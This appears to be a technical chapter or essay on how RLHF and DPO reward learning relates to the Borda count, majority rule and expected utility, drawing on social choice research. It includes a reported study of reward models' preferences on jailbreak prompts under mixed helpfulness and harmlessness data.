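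P(player 1 beats player 2) = u₁ / (u₁ + u₂)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with u = e^r. Zermelo then chose the strengths that made the actual results most probable, which is how developers fit reward models today.

As Glickman describes, Zermelo also proved that when every player meets every other equally often, the fitted strengths rank the players by total wins. If we treat players as answers and games as votes, this is the Borda order. The new method therefore agreed with the usual ranking for balanced schedules and could also handle unbalanced ones. Zermelo tried it on the New York tournament of 1924. The winner, Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician and former world champion, wrote to Zermelo in appreciation.

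Few others noticed the paper. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, date its discovery by statisticians to the mid-1960s. In the meantime, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, and Lester Ford independently proved the result about total wins in 1957. Around 1960, Arpad Elo developed chess ratings that rest on the same model, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work.

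Halpern and colleagues say that these early authors all assumed the results followed the Bradley-Terry model. They credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version closest to the modern theorem.

Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF and used it to study hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instruction they received. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some comparisons record which answer is more helpful and others which is more harmless, but a model trained on all of them together has no input that distinguishes the two kinds. The observed win shares are averages over whatever is hidden, so the theorem applies to both identity and instructions. The two instructions then act like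 two groups of voters, and the reward model ranks answers by the Borda count of their combined votes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a small simulation. The alternatives were the numbers from 0 to 1. Each number below 0.8 was worth its own value, and each number from 0.8 upwards was worth either twice its value or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. Their definitions imply that the average win rate climbs to 0.9 just below 0.8 and then drops to 0.45, because the high numbers lose to those below 0.8 when the coin flip makes them worth nothing. The learned scores followed the win rates closely. The conditions were favourable, with plenty of data and one simple variable, so the result doesn't show how closely a reward model for real chatbot answers follows the win rates.

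### The version for DPO

DPO uses the same loss, but with a score that the trained model's own probabilities imply. With β as the strength of training, this is

implied score of y = (1/β) · log(trained probability of y / reference probability of y)

If the trained model can give any probability to any answer, its implied scores can vary as freely as a reward model's scores. Probabilities must add up to one, but this only fixes a constant shared by all the implied scores, and the loss depends only on their differences. The proof for reward models therefore also applies here. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data, the ratio of trained to reference probability ranks the answers by their average win rates.

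*Aggregation* makes the stronger claim that DPO raises each answer's probability in proportion to its Borda score. The chapter's derivation doesn't support this, because it ends with the same equation as step 3, which shows that the ratios rise with the win rates but not how fast. Shirali and colleagues know of no general formula for the solution.

In the colours example, the ratios of trained to reference probability can be far from proportional to the win rates. The win rates of red, blue and green are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, or 3.5 to 3 to 1. With β = 1, the ratios of trained to reference probability are about 4.7 to 3.5 to 1. With β = 10, they are roughly 5 million to 240,000 to 1. The order is the same in each case, but with β = 10 red's ratio is about 20 times blue's, even though its win rate is only slightly higher.

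### The most boosted answer may not be the most common one

The theorem is about how much training raises or lowers each answer's probability, and the final probability also depends on the starting one. Suppose the reference policy outputs blue 60% of the time, green 30% and red 10%, and the comparisons still cover all pairs equally.

| | Reference policy | After RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | After RLHF or DPO, β = 10 |
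|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | 16% | 78% |
| Blue | 60% | 73% | 22% |
| Green | 30% | 11% | 0% |

With β = 1, red's probability rises by about 65%, the largest relative gain, while blue's rises by 22%. Blue remains by far the most common answer because it was initially six times as likely as red. Red overtakes blue only when β is above about 5.9, where red's higher score outweighs that initial difference.

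Blue's share rises under weak training and falls under strong training, although its win rate is 60% in both cases. An answer gains probability only if its e^(β·r) is above the average over answers sampled from the reference policy. As β grows, that average depends almost entirely on the top answer, and eventually every other answer loses probability. A win rate above one half therefore does not guarantee that training will make an answer more common.

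These numbers apply when the developer chose the pairs separately from the reference policy. But developers often have annotators compare answers sampled from the reference policy. D is then the reference policy, so an answer's win rate depends mostly on how it does against the model's most common answers.

### Using the win rate directly

Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a relative of DPO that, as Shirali and colleagues point out, has the average win rate as its objective. It looks for a model whose answers win as often as possible, with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The ideal solution has the same form as for RLHF, with the win rate in place of the learned score:

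new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β · average win rate of y)

IPO is therefore connected to the Borda count much more directly than RLHF and DPO are. In IPO, the logarithm of each answer's gain is β times its win rate, plus a constant shared by all answers, although the gain itself isn't proportional to the win rate. In RLHF and DPO, the Borda order is a by-product of fitting scores, and we know the distances between answers only after solving the equations.

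With the same reference policy as before and β = 10, a model trained with IPO would answer blue 68% of the time, red 31% and green 1%. Red and blue differ by 0.1 in win rate, compared with 0.31 in fitted score, so red overtakes blue only when β reaches about 18. The same value of β therefore means weaker training in IPO than in DPO, and a fair comparison of the two methods would have to adjust for this.

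The larger difference appears when people agree. If there are only two answers and everyone prefers the first, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows. With unlimited training, DPO would therefore drive the second answer's probability to zero, however small β is. Win rates can't differ by more than 1, so IPO can raise the first answer's probability relative to the second's by at most a factor of e^β, or about 2.7 when β = 1.

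## When does reward learning stop matching the Borda count?

A reward model ranks answers as the Borda count would if it learns from everyone's votes, its training pairs compare every answer with the same rivals, and it can give each answer any score. Any of these conditions can fail in training. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice on each pair, the model ranks blue first instead of red. If answers are compared with different rivals, the fitted order can depend on which pairs the developer chose. And because a real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, it can score an answer below one that everybody likes less.

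### Keeping only the majority's choice

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's answer before training, on the view that minority votes are noise. The proof of the Borda theorem still works on the reduced data, but each pair counts as a single win for one side. An answer's total is therefore the number of other answers it beats by majority, so the model ranks answers by the Copeland rule.

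| | Votes won (out of 10) | Majorities won (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 1 |
| Blue | 6 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 0 |

A model trained on the reduced labels ranks blue first, red second and green third, because each of blue's two 3–2 wins now counts as much as red's 5–0 win over green.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call this method Copeland RLHF and suggest it for developers who collect several labels per pair. They prove that, when people submit complete rankings, the method ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists and never reverses a unanimous preference. Because a Condorcet winner never loses in the reduced data, the loss has a minimum at finite scores only if it includes a small penalty for large scores, like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues use.

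The method also discards information that is useful when majorities form a cycle. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, each candidate wins one majority contest, so the method gives all three the same score, while the Borda count puts B clearly ahead.

A majority label also depends on who votes. Suppose a developer draws a few random annotators for each pair from a large population that splits the same way as our five people. Let q be the chance that most of them choose blue over red, which is also the chance that most choose blue over green. Blue's average win rate in the reduced data is then q. Red always beats green and beats blue with probability 1 − q, so its average is 1 − q/2. Blue overtakes red only if q is above two thirds. With three annotators per pair, q is about 65%, and the model still puts red first. With five, q is about 68%, and blue comes first. Small panels therefore give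 results between those of the two rules, and taking a majority of three may not change the winner.

### Does a single label per pair respect majorities?

Most developers can't afford even three labels per pair. Xiao and colleagues argue that this explains why RLHF works well in practice even though the Borda count can override majorities. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair, that different annotators may label different pairs, and that the labels may form cycles. Under these assumptions, they prove that reward learning puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and reproduces the majority ranking if the majorities form one.

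When each pair has only one label, the preferred option wins that pair by one vote to zero. Counting votes therefore gives the same totals as counting majorities, so the Borda count and the Copeland rule produce the same ranking.

But the "majority" in this theorem is one person. Suppose the developer picks a random member of our group for each pair of colours and asks which they prefer. Everyone prefers red to green, so only the results of the two comparisons with blue can vary.

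| Labels in the contests involving blue | Chance | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|
| Blue beats red and green | 36% | blue, red, green |
| Blue beats red, green beats blue | 24% | three-way tie |
| Red beats blue, blue beats green | 24% | red, blue, green |
| Red and green beat blue | 16% | red, green, blue |

The theorem holds in every row because the model is always consistent with the labels it was given. But red comes first 40% of the time and blue only 36%, although a majority of the group prefers blue to each of the others. In the second row, the model ranks red and green equally, although everyone prefers red. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that single labels can break unanimity in this way.

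If one randomly chosen annotator ranks all three colours instead, the model copies that person's ranking, so blue comes first 60% of the time. This is closer to what the majority wants, but only because a randomly chosen annotator is more likely than not to belong to the majority.

A reward model also doesn't learn each prompt separately. Suppose 1,000 prompts ask for the same choice in slightly different words, and each pair gets one label per prompt. About 600 labels prefer blue to red, and 400 prefer red to blue. If the model treats the prompts alike, it fits those shares, and red gets the highest score.

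The loss is a sum over labels, so its expected value is the same whether the labels on one prompt come from one person or several. A random annotator prefers blue to red with probability 0.6, so the expected penalty is 0.6 times the penalty for a blue win plus 0.4 times the penalty for a red win. This is the same loss we would get by asking everybody, and minimizing it gives the Borda order.

Single labels therefore preserve majority preferences only if the model memorises each prompt, or if people agree so strongly that one person's view is nearly always the majority's. In the second case, the Borda count would rarely override a majority anyway. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of saving money on labels, and warn that it may disappear when developers collect more labels.

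### When answers face different rivals

The theorem also requires that no answer meets systematically weaker or stronger opponents than another.

With three answers, how often each pair is compared only changes how much each rival counts. Suppose a developer collects extra votes on red against blue because the contest is close. Once that pair comes up more than twice as often as each of the other two, blue gets the highest score. The result is still a Borda count, but green counts for less as a rival. If the developer never compares red with green, the model cannot learn that everyone prefers red to green. Blue then comes first and the other two tie, because each wins 40% of its votes against blue.

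With four answers, the link to win rates can break completely. Suppose four people have these rankings:

- A, B, C, D
- B, C, D, A
- C, D, A, B
- D, A, B, C

Each answer is ranked first, second, third and fourth once, so the Borda count gives a four-way tie. Now suppose A to D are successive versions of a model's answer, and the developer compares each version only with the next. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, each by 3 votes to 1. The Bradley-Terry model can fit these three results exactly if each answer's score is about 1.10 higher than the next one's.

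B and C both win half of their comparisons, but B gets a higher score because B lost to A, while C won against D. The model also predicts that 96% of people prefer A to D, but three of the four people, who were never asked to compare the two, prefer D.

Zermelo wanted this adjustment for the strength of opponents in chess tournaments, and it helps when the Bradley-Terry model is right. Another population could produce the same three results and really prefer A to D 96% of the time. The developer can't tell the two populations apart without comparing A and D. Uneven pairing is therefore fairly harmless only when people's choices reflect a shared quality scale.

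Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) showed in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that models of this kind don't always follow the majority. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this result relies on comparing some pairs more often than others. But the same failure can occur when all pairs are compared equally often, as in the colours example, where every pair has five votes.

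### How a model can overrule everybody

When each answer has its own free score, the model never reverses a unanimous preference, because the Borda count never does. Ge and colleagues show that the model can reverse one when the scores share parameters.

Ge and colleagues study the simplest model of this kind. Each answer has a fixed list of numerical features, which could come from a pretrained language model, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Training chooses only the weights. They also assume that each annotator ranks answers by a weighted sum of the same features, so the model could represent any one annotator's ranking perfectly. They prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss can reverse a unanimous preference, even when every annotator ranks all the answers. The same holds for a broad class of convex losses.

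Their proof uses six answers, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) notes that four are enough. Suppose the only features are detail and politeness, measured relative to answer Y. Three of four annotators value both equally. The fourth wants less detail and doesn't care about politeness.

| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
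| W | 1.5 | 1 | 1.39 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.005 | 0.01 | −0.008 |

The first three annotators rank W, X, Z, Y, and the fourth ranks Z, Y, X, W. All four prefer Z to Y, the first three because it is more polite and the fourth because it is less detailed. But the best-fitting model gives detail a weight of about 1.08 and politeness a weight of about −0.23, even though three annotators like politeness and none dislikes it. As a result, Z scores lower than Y.

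The negative weight on politeness comes from the other answers. W and X are equally polite, so the model can separate them only by detail. The best compromise puts W about 0.54 ahead of X, and W has half a point more detail, so a full point of detail must be worth about 1.08. X has a full point more detail than Y but should lead Y by only about 0.85. The negative weight on politeness removes the excess.

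The unanimous votes for Z over Y can't prevent this, because the two answers are almost identical. With any moderate weights, their scores are nearly equal, and the penalty for that pair stays close to log 2, or 0.69, whichever scores higher. Putting Z first would hardly reduce this penalty and would make the other comparisons fit worse. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to spending a limited budget. Disagreement over the other pairs keeps the weights from growing, and the model uses them where they reduce the loss most, on pairs that differ a lot or in common ways.

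A gap this small between two scores would rarely matter in practice. The negative weight on politeness is more worrying because it would also apply to new answers. A rude answer would score higher than an equally detailed polite one, no matter how much ruder it was.

### A rule that respects unanimity

Reducing the votes to majorities solves only part of the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels recovers the majority ranking whenever some set of weights can produce it. Sometimes no weights can, and the model has to disagree with the majority on some pair of options. The labels don't show which majorities were unanimous, so any rule that uses only majorities will sometimes rank a pair in the opposite order from every voter.

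Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that doesn't minimise a loss. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the answers that come first in at least one of these rankings, it puts the one with the highest Copeland score first. It then fills second place in the same way, keeping the first choice fixed, and so on. In the example it returns W, X, Z, Y, the ranking that three of the four annotators share.

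The rule ranks one answer above another when every annotator does, matches the majority ranking when the model can express it, and puts an answer first if most annotators do. Moving the winning answer up on an annotator's ballot never makes it lose. The computation is manageable because the number of small linear programs to solve grows with the square of the number of answers.

Getting the data is the harder part, because applying the rule requires knowing which option the majority prefers in each pair and whether everyone agrees, and a single label shows neither. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this by sampling, or fitting a separate model to each annotator and using the models' predictions as votes, as the food charity's system did. They present theoretical results and don't claim that the rule trains better language models.

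### Would a larger model or better data help?

Replacing the simple weighted sum with a more flexible reward model does not always prevent these failures. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, even with simple annotators, unanimity can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer, a fixed width of at least two, and a limit on the size of its parameters. This can happen with only three annotators and two features.

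In these proofs, making a more flexible model fail takes more answers. A polynomial of degree d fails on d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 4 for a weighted sum (degree one) and 112 for degree ten. The positions of the answers are also carefully chosen. The proofs therefore show that a model isn't guaranteed to respect a unanimous preference, but not how often a large model would contradict one on ordinary data. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

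Large groups are seldom unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind a setting where the "voters" are a few written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, uses such principles to guide comparisons between answers. If one answer is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, all three principles favor it, and a reward model that prefers the other answer is plainly wrong.

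They also show that better data can restore the guarantee, at least for weighted sums. We can think of each comparison as an arrow from one answer's features to the other's. If the arrows all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions, the fitted model respects every unanimous preference, including those between answers that nobody compared. The result requires at least two voters who want different things. The model can still fail if the arrows cover all directions evenly but are longer in some directions than in others.

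A developer can rescale the feature differences to equal length before computing the loss. In the example with W, X, Y and Z, this puts Z above Y, because the comparison between them, on which everyone agrees, now counts as much as the others. Covering all directions is harder and may require new comparisons or different weights on the old ones. Real features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a developer would need.

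Even with ideal coverage, the model doesn't always follow majorities, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If 51% of voters wanted one direction and 49% another, the second group would have no influence under a strict majority rule, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse the result. Many developers might prefer a compromise between the two directions.

### What the model can tell apart

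A reward model must give the same score to answers with identical features. Suppose its features don't distinguish red from green. Since 60% of people prefer blue to each of them, the model scores blue 0.41 higher than both. If the features did distinguish them, red would score highest. The model still carries out a Borda count, but it ranks groups of indistinguishable answers by their members' average win rates.

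*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from features that hide differences people care about. The second comes from disagreements, such as cycles, that the features reveal but no single set of scores can fit. Finer features reduce the first part and tend to increase the second.

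Their example doesn't show their conclusion that richer features can make a reward model worse overall. It has three answers in a cycle, each beating the next with a probability of two thirds. If the features distinguish all three answers, the model's best prediction is an even split on every pair. The same is true if the features don't distinguish two of the answers, so the total loss is the same and only the explanation for it changes.

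A model with finer features can always reproduce a coarser model's scores by leaving the extra detail unused, so its lowest achievable loss on the full population can't be higher if its scores are otherwise unrestricted. In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. This may help in choosing a model's size, but the increase in loss beyond that point probably comes from how they fitted or restricted the scores. We can be more confident that the choice of features also affects which answer wins.

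### Which assumptions do real systems meet?

Of the theorem's conditions, published training methods come closest to meeting the one on how answers are paired. In the usual setup, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, the language model generates both answers to a prompt. If it samples them independently, they come from the same distribution, as the theorem requires. For InstructGPT, from 2022, annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time. A full ranking compares every answer with every other once, giving 6 to 36 comparisons, so no answer has an easier set of rivals. Such balance isn't guaranteed in datasets that combine answers from different models or stages of training.

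OpenAI collected just one label each for most InstructGPT comparisons, which leads to the Borda count on average, while Halpern and colleagues cite many projects that keep only majority answers. Published datasets often omit the individual votes, so outsiders can't always check which rule a model has learned or how close the majorities were.

No real system sets each answer's score independently. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design, in which one network reads a prompt with an answer and computes a single score, usually from its internal state at the end of the text. Developers often train the whole network, not just the final weights, as Halpern and colleagues note, so the network can adapt its features to the votes. It is therefore far more flexible than the models in the proofs, but its scores still depend on one another because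 the same network computes them all.

The assumption of unlimited data is the furthest from reality. Even 36 comparisons from one person don't show how other people would rank the same answers. The model has to estimate those rankings from votes on similar prompts, so its scores depend on which prompts it treats as similar. This matters most when answers have close scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) finds that rewards are easier to learn when the margins between answers are large. Red leads blue by only 0.31 in the ideal fit, so a real reward model could easily reverse them, but it is much less likely to move green out of last place.

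## What does the Borda count do when people care about answers to different degrees?

A ballot shows that someone prefers blue to red, but not by how much. The Borda count therefore gives a mild preference and a desperate need the same points whenever they produce the same ranking. If a minority has far more at stake than the majority, the most valuable answer can come last. But a few people with extreme preferences also can't decide the result for everyone else. A developer can't tell from ordinary comparisons which of these situations applies, so researchers have proposed collecting other evidence of how strongly people feel, such as how long they take to choose.

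### Utility and hidden context

To talk about strength of preference, we need utilities, which are numbers that measure how good each answer is for a person. Unlike ranks, utilities show how much better one answer is than another, so a gain of 10 is worth as much as ten gains of 1. An answer's expected utility is its average utility over everyone who might receive it. This average makes sense only if we can compare one person's gains with another's.

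The five ballots in the colour example are consistent with many sets of utilities. If everyone values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their last at 0, the average utilities are the Borda scores divided by five, and red is best. If blue's three supporters instead value blue at 10, red at 1 and green at 0, the average utility is 6 for blue and 1.4 for red.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where this matters. A company builds a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions, and asks its users which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the users come from wealthier families and would rather read about something else. Suppose they make up 80% of users, and that the utilities are as follows:

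| | Wealthier students (80%) | Poorer students (20%) | Expected utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Deadlines | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Grant information | 4 | 20 | 7.2 | 0.2 |

Grant information has the highest expected utility but the lowest Borda score. Raising its value to the poorer students from 20 to 1,000 wouldn't change any votes.

A student's family income is hidden context here because it isn't part of the reward model's input. If it were, the chatbot could give grant information to the students who need it and essay tips to the rest, and there would be no conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues also treat facts that only the annotator can see and random lapses of judgment as hidden context.

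### An average of percentiles

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove an identity that explains how the Borda count and expected utility differ. An answer's percentile for a person is the share of rival answers that this person likes less, with ties counting half. Then:

average win rate of y = average over people of (y's percentile for that person)

expected utility of y = average over people of (y's utility to that person)

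The first line holds because we can calculate the win rate one person at a time. For each person, the share of rivals that y beats is y's percentile. Grant information has a percentile of 0 for the wealthier students and 1 for the poorer ones, which averages to 0.2 across all students.

Percentiles run from 0 to 1 for everybody, so the Borda count removes differences in how much people have at stake overall. It also shrinks the differences between answers near the extremes of each person's scale. Suppose someone's utilities for the possible answers roughly follow a normal distribution. An answer that improves from average to one standard deviation above average rises from the 50th percentile to the 84th. An equal improvement from two standard deviations above average to three raises it by only about two percentile points.

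The shrinking harms people with unusually strong needs, like the poorer students. It also hides rare but serious harms. If a piece of medical advice is slightly more convenient for most people and dangerous for a few, the few can do no more than rank it last.

But the shrinking can also protect people. Suppose 1% of users value a piece of propaganda at 1,000, everyone else values it at −5, and all users value a neutral answer at 0. The propaganda has an expected utility of about 5, so a chatbot that maximised expected utility would choose it. The Borda count favours the neutral answer, because 99% of users prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Neither formula distinguishes a student in need from a fanatic, so someone has to judge which strong preferences deserve extra weight.

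The Borda count also favours compromises that nobody likes much, because it understates strong preferences. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and illustrate it with three equally large groups of people who want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

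If people always choose the summary they prefer, the medium one has an average win rate of 67%, and the others have 42% each. Shirali and colleagues assume instead that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so people sometimes pick the option they like less. The medium summary then leads by only half a percentage point. With this kind of noise, the choices carry some information about how strongly people feel, because people with strong preferences choose more consistently than people who hardly care.

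They also looked for this effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated the utility of each of the four possible replies for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count put the third reply first, although each group ranked it second or third. The last reply, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the survey asked people about their own plans, not which reply should win, and because the utilities depend on the formula used to estimate them.

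### When does the Borda order match expected utility?

A reward model ranks answers by expected utility if hidden context affects every answer in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues write each person's utility for an answer as the answer's expected utility plus a personal deviation. The deviations must be independent across answers and have the same distribution for each. An answer with higher expected utility than another must also have a better than even chance of beating it, which is true for some distributions of the deviations, such as normal and uniform ones. The answer with higher expected utility then has the higher average win rate, as under the Bradley-Terry model.

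This describes random errors reasonably well, but not lasting differences between people. In the college example, everyone agrees about essay tips, so the deviation is always 0. For grant information, it is −3.2 for the wealthier students and +12.8 for the poorer ones.

The Borda count can get the order wrong even when a majority agrees with expected utility on every pair. In the colours example, when blue's supporters value it at 10, the order by expected utility is blue, red, green. A majority agrees with that order on all three pairs, but the Borda count still puts red first.

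Another algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because the votes don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations choosing between two answers. In one population, half the people gain 3 from switching to the second answer and the other half lose 1, so the average person gains 1. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so the average person loses 1. The votes split evenly in both populations, so no method that uses only the votes can choose correctly for both.

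Even when people's choices are noisy, the Borda count can favor the answer with lower average utility. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first answer by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer the second by 5. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first answer wins about 51.4% of the time, although the second is better by 0.8 on average. The votes would look the same if everyone preferred the first answer by about 0.05. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers can't in general recover average utility from such votes unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with its lead in utility. Developers can still limit the possible loss, and researchers measure the worst case with a ratio called distortion.

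### A test where the best answers rank in the middle

The simulation that Siththaranjan and colleagues used to check the Borda theorem also shows how far the two orders can diverge. Each alternative was a number a between 0 and 1. Its utility was a if a was below 0.8, and otherwise was either 2a or 0 with equal probability. The expected utility is a in both cases, so the best alternative is 1.

We can work out the average win rates directly:

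- A number a below 0.8 always beats the smaller numbers, which make up a share a of the total. Half the time, it also beats the top fifth because the coin flip has made them worthless. Its win rate is a + 0.1.
- A number a from 0.8 upwards beats all the smaller numbers when it is worth 2a. When it is worth nothing, it ties with the rest of the top fifth, which counts as a win rate of 0.1, and loses to almost everything else. Its overall win rate is a/2 + 0.05.

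The best number, 1, and the number 0.45 both have a win rate of 0.55. The whole top fifth ranks level with the numbers from 0.35 to 0.45 and below every number between 0.45 and 0.8.

A cautious person might agree with part of this ranking and prefer a certain 0.79 to an even chance of 2 or nothing. But the votes don't reflect any judgment about risk, since the win rates would be the same if the lucky outcome were worth 200 instead of 2.

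### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether hidden context could make chatbots easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick into giving harmful answers. They used the Anthropic dataset, in which annotators were told to judge some pairs of answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. In the original data, a reward model could predict the instruction from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were written to provoke bad behaviour. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 was given the same instruction as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

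They then trained reward models from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts. Each pair contained one safe answer and one harmful one.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Chose the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

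The model trained on harmlessness data rarely scored a harmful answer higher, but it was no better than chance at identifying a helpful one. The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in 47 of the 187 pairs. A harmful answer that does what the user asked can get enough helpfulness votes to outscore a refusal.

As a remedy, the researchers proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s for each answer:

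P(y beats y′) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²))

The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In the simulation with numbers, 0.9 wins half its comparisons with 0.1 and half with 0.7. No single score for 0.9 can explain both results, but a very wide range of scores can, and DPL correctly gave wide ranges to the numbers above 0.8.

The researchers then tried scoring each answer cautiously, using a low estimate that the true score should exceed 99% of the time. A harmful answer may have a higher average score than a refusal but a wider range of possible scores, so this method can rank the refusal higher.

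| Model trained on both kinds of data | Preferred the harmful answer | Chose the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Modelling a distribution made the problem slightly worse on its own, and the improvement came from cautious scoring. Caution helps here because the disputed answer is the harmful one. In the college example, by contrast, grant information has the widest range, so cautious scoring would give it a 4, below both essay tips and deadlines. The experiment tested only the reward models' preferences, not chatbots trained with them, and its rates don't apply to today's much stronger models.

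DPL was more convincing as a way to detect hidden context. The version with normal distributions attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when it learned from helpfulness data alone, 77% when it learned from harmlessness data alone, and only 53% when it learned from both.

Later work shows that these ranges do not reliably measure how much people differ. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method of a very common type, which includes DPL, can consistently estimate the spread of people's utility differences from anonymous comparisons. To get its estimates, DPL assumes that the scores of two competing answers vary independently, but an annotator's needs or instructions usually affect both scores. A wide range is therefore best treated as a warning, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers examine such answers by hand.

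### What can a second comparison reveal?

When votes split evenly, everyone may be guessing, or half the people may firmly prefer one answer and half the other. Asking the same person the same question twice can distinguish these cases. If everyone is guessing, one person's two replies differ half the time, just as replies from two different people do, whereas if everyone has a firm view, a person's two replies always match.

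Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) turn this into an exact measure in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. They count each choice as +1 or −1 and average each person's choices over many repetitions. The variance of these averages across people is twice the difference between the rate at which two different people disagree and the rate at which one person's repeated answers disagree.

Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't show whether someone is guessing or would have called it a tie if the form had allowed it. Annotators also need an option to abstain. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repetition and abstention together identify both the lasting disagreement and the share of these undecided replies, though they tested this only on synthetic data. The method still doesn't measure how strongly people care. A poorer student with a strong preference for grant information would choose it every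 time, but a wealthier student with a slight, steady preference for essay tips would be just as consistent.

If choices are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, how consistently a person chooses one answer over another does show how strongly they prefer it. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much utilities vary, and correct the DPO loss for it. In a small simulation, standard DPO favoured compromise answers, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average utility.

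They also show that if every group of users labels every pair, we can recover average utility exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all groups agree. Suppose there are two groups, and the first answer's utility exceeds the second's by d₁ for one group and d₂ for the other. The odds that both groups choose the first answer rather than both choosing the second are e^(d₁ + d₂). The exponent is twice the average difference in utility, so half the log of the odds gives the average.

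The drawback is that strongly opposed groups almost never agree. If one group prefers the first answer by 5 and the other prefers the second by the same amount, they give the same label only about once in 75 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no loss of this direct kind can use the other labels and still find the right answer. They suggest training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores. This uses all the data but requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

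The researchers tried the agreement method on a language model with 8 billion parameters and three simulated groups that liked answers of different lengths. The reward model's agreement with the true average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. To build the training data, they resampled the groups' labels for each pair until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

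A developer can learn even more by asking the same person different questions if preferences have a simple structure. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They also assume that everyone's weights have the same overall size, and that the developer can compare answers that differ in any direction. One comparison per person is then enough to find the average weights, and so the answer with the highest expected utility.

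To see why, suppose we ask one person about feature differences in all directions and average the differences they approve of. The average points in the direction of that person's weights. If we instead ask many people one random question each, the overall average is the same as if we had asked each of them every question.

This is consistent with the impossibility results because the assumptions supply the missing information. In particular, assuming that everyone's weights are the same size fixes in advance how much each person counts. The method could show that poorer students care about grants more than about anything else, but not that they have more at stake than wealthier students.

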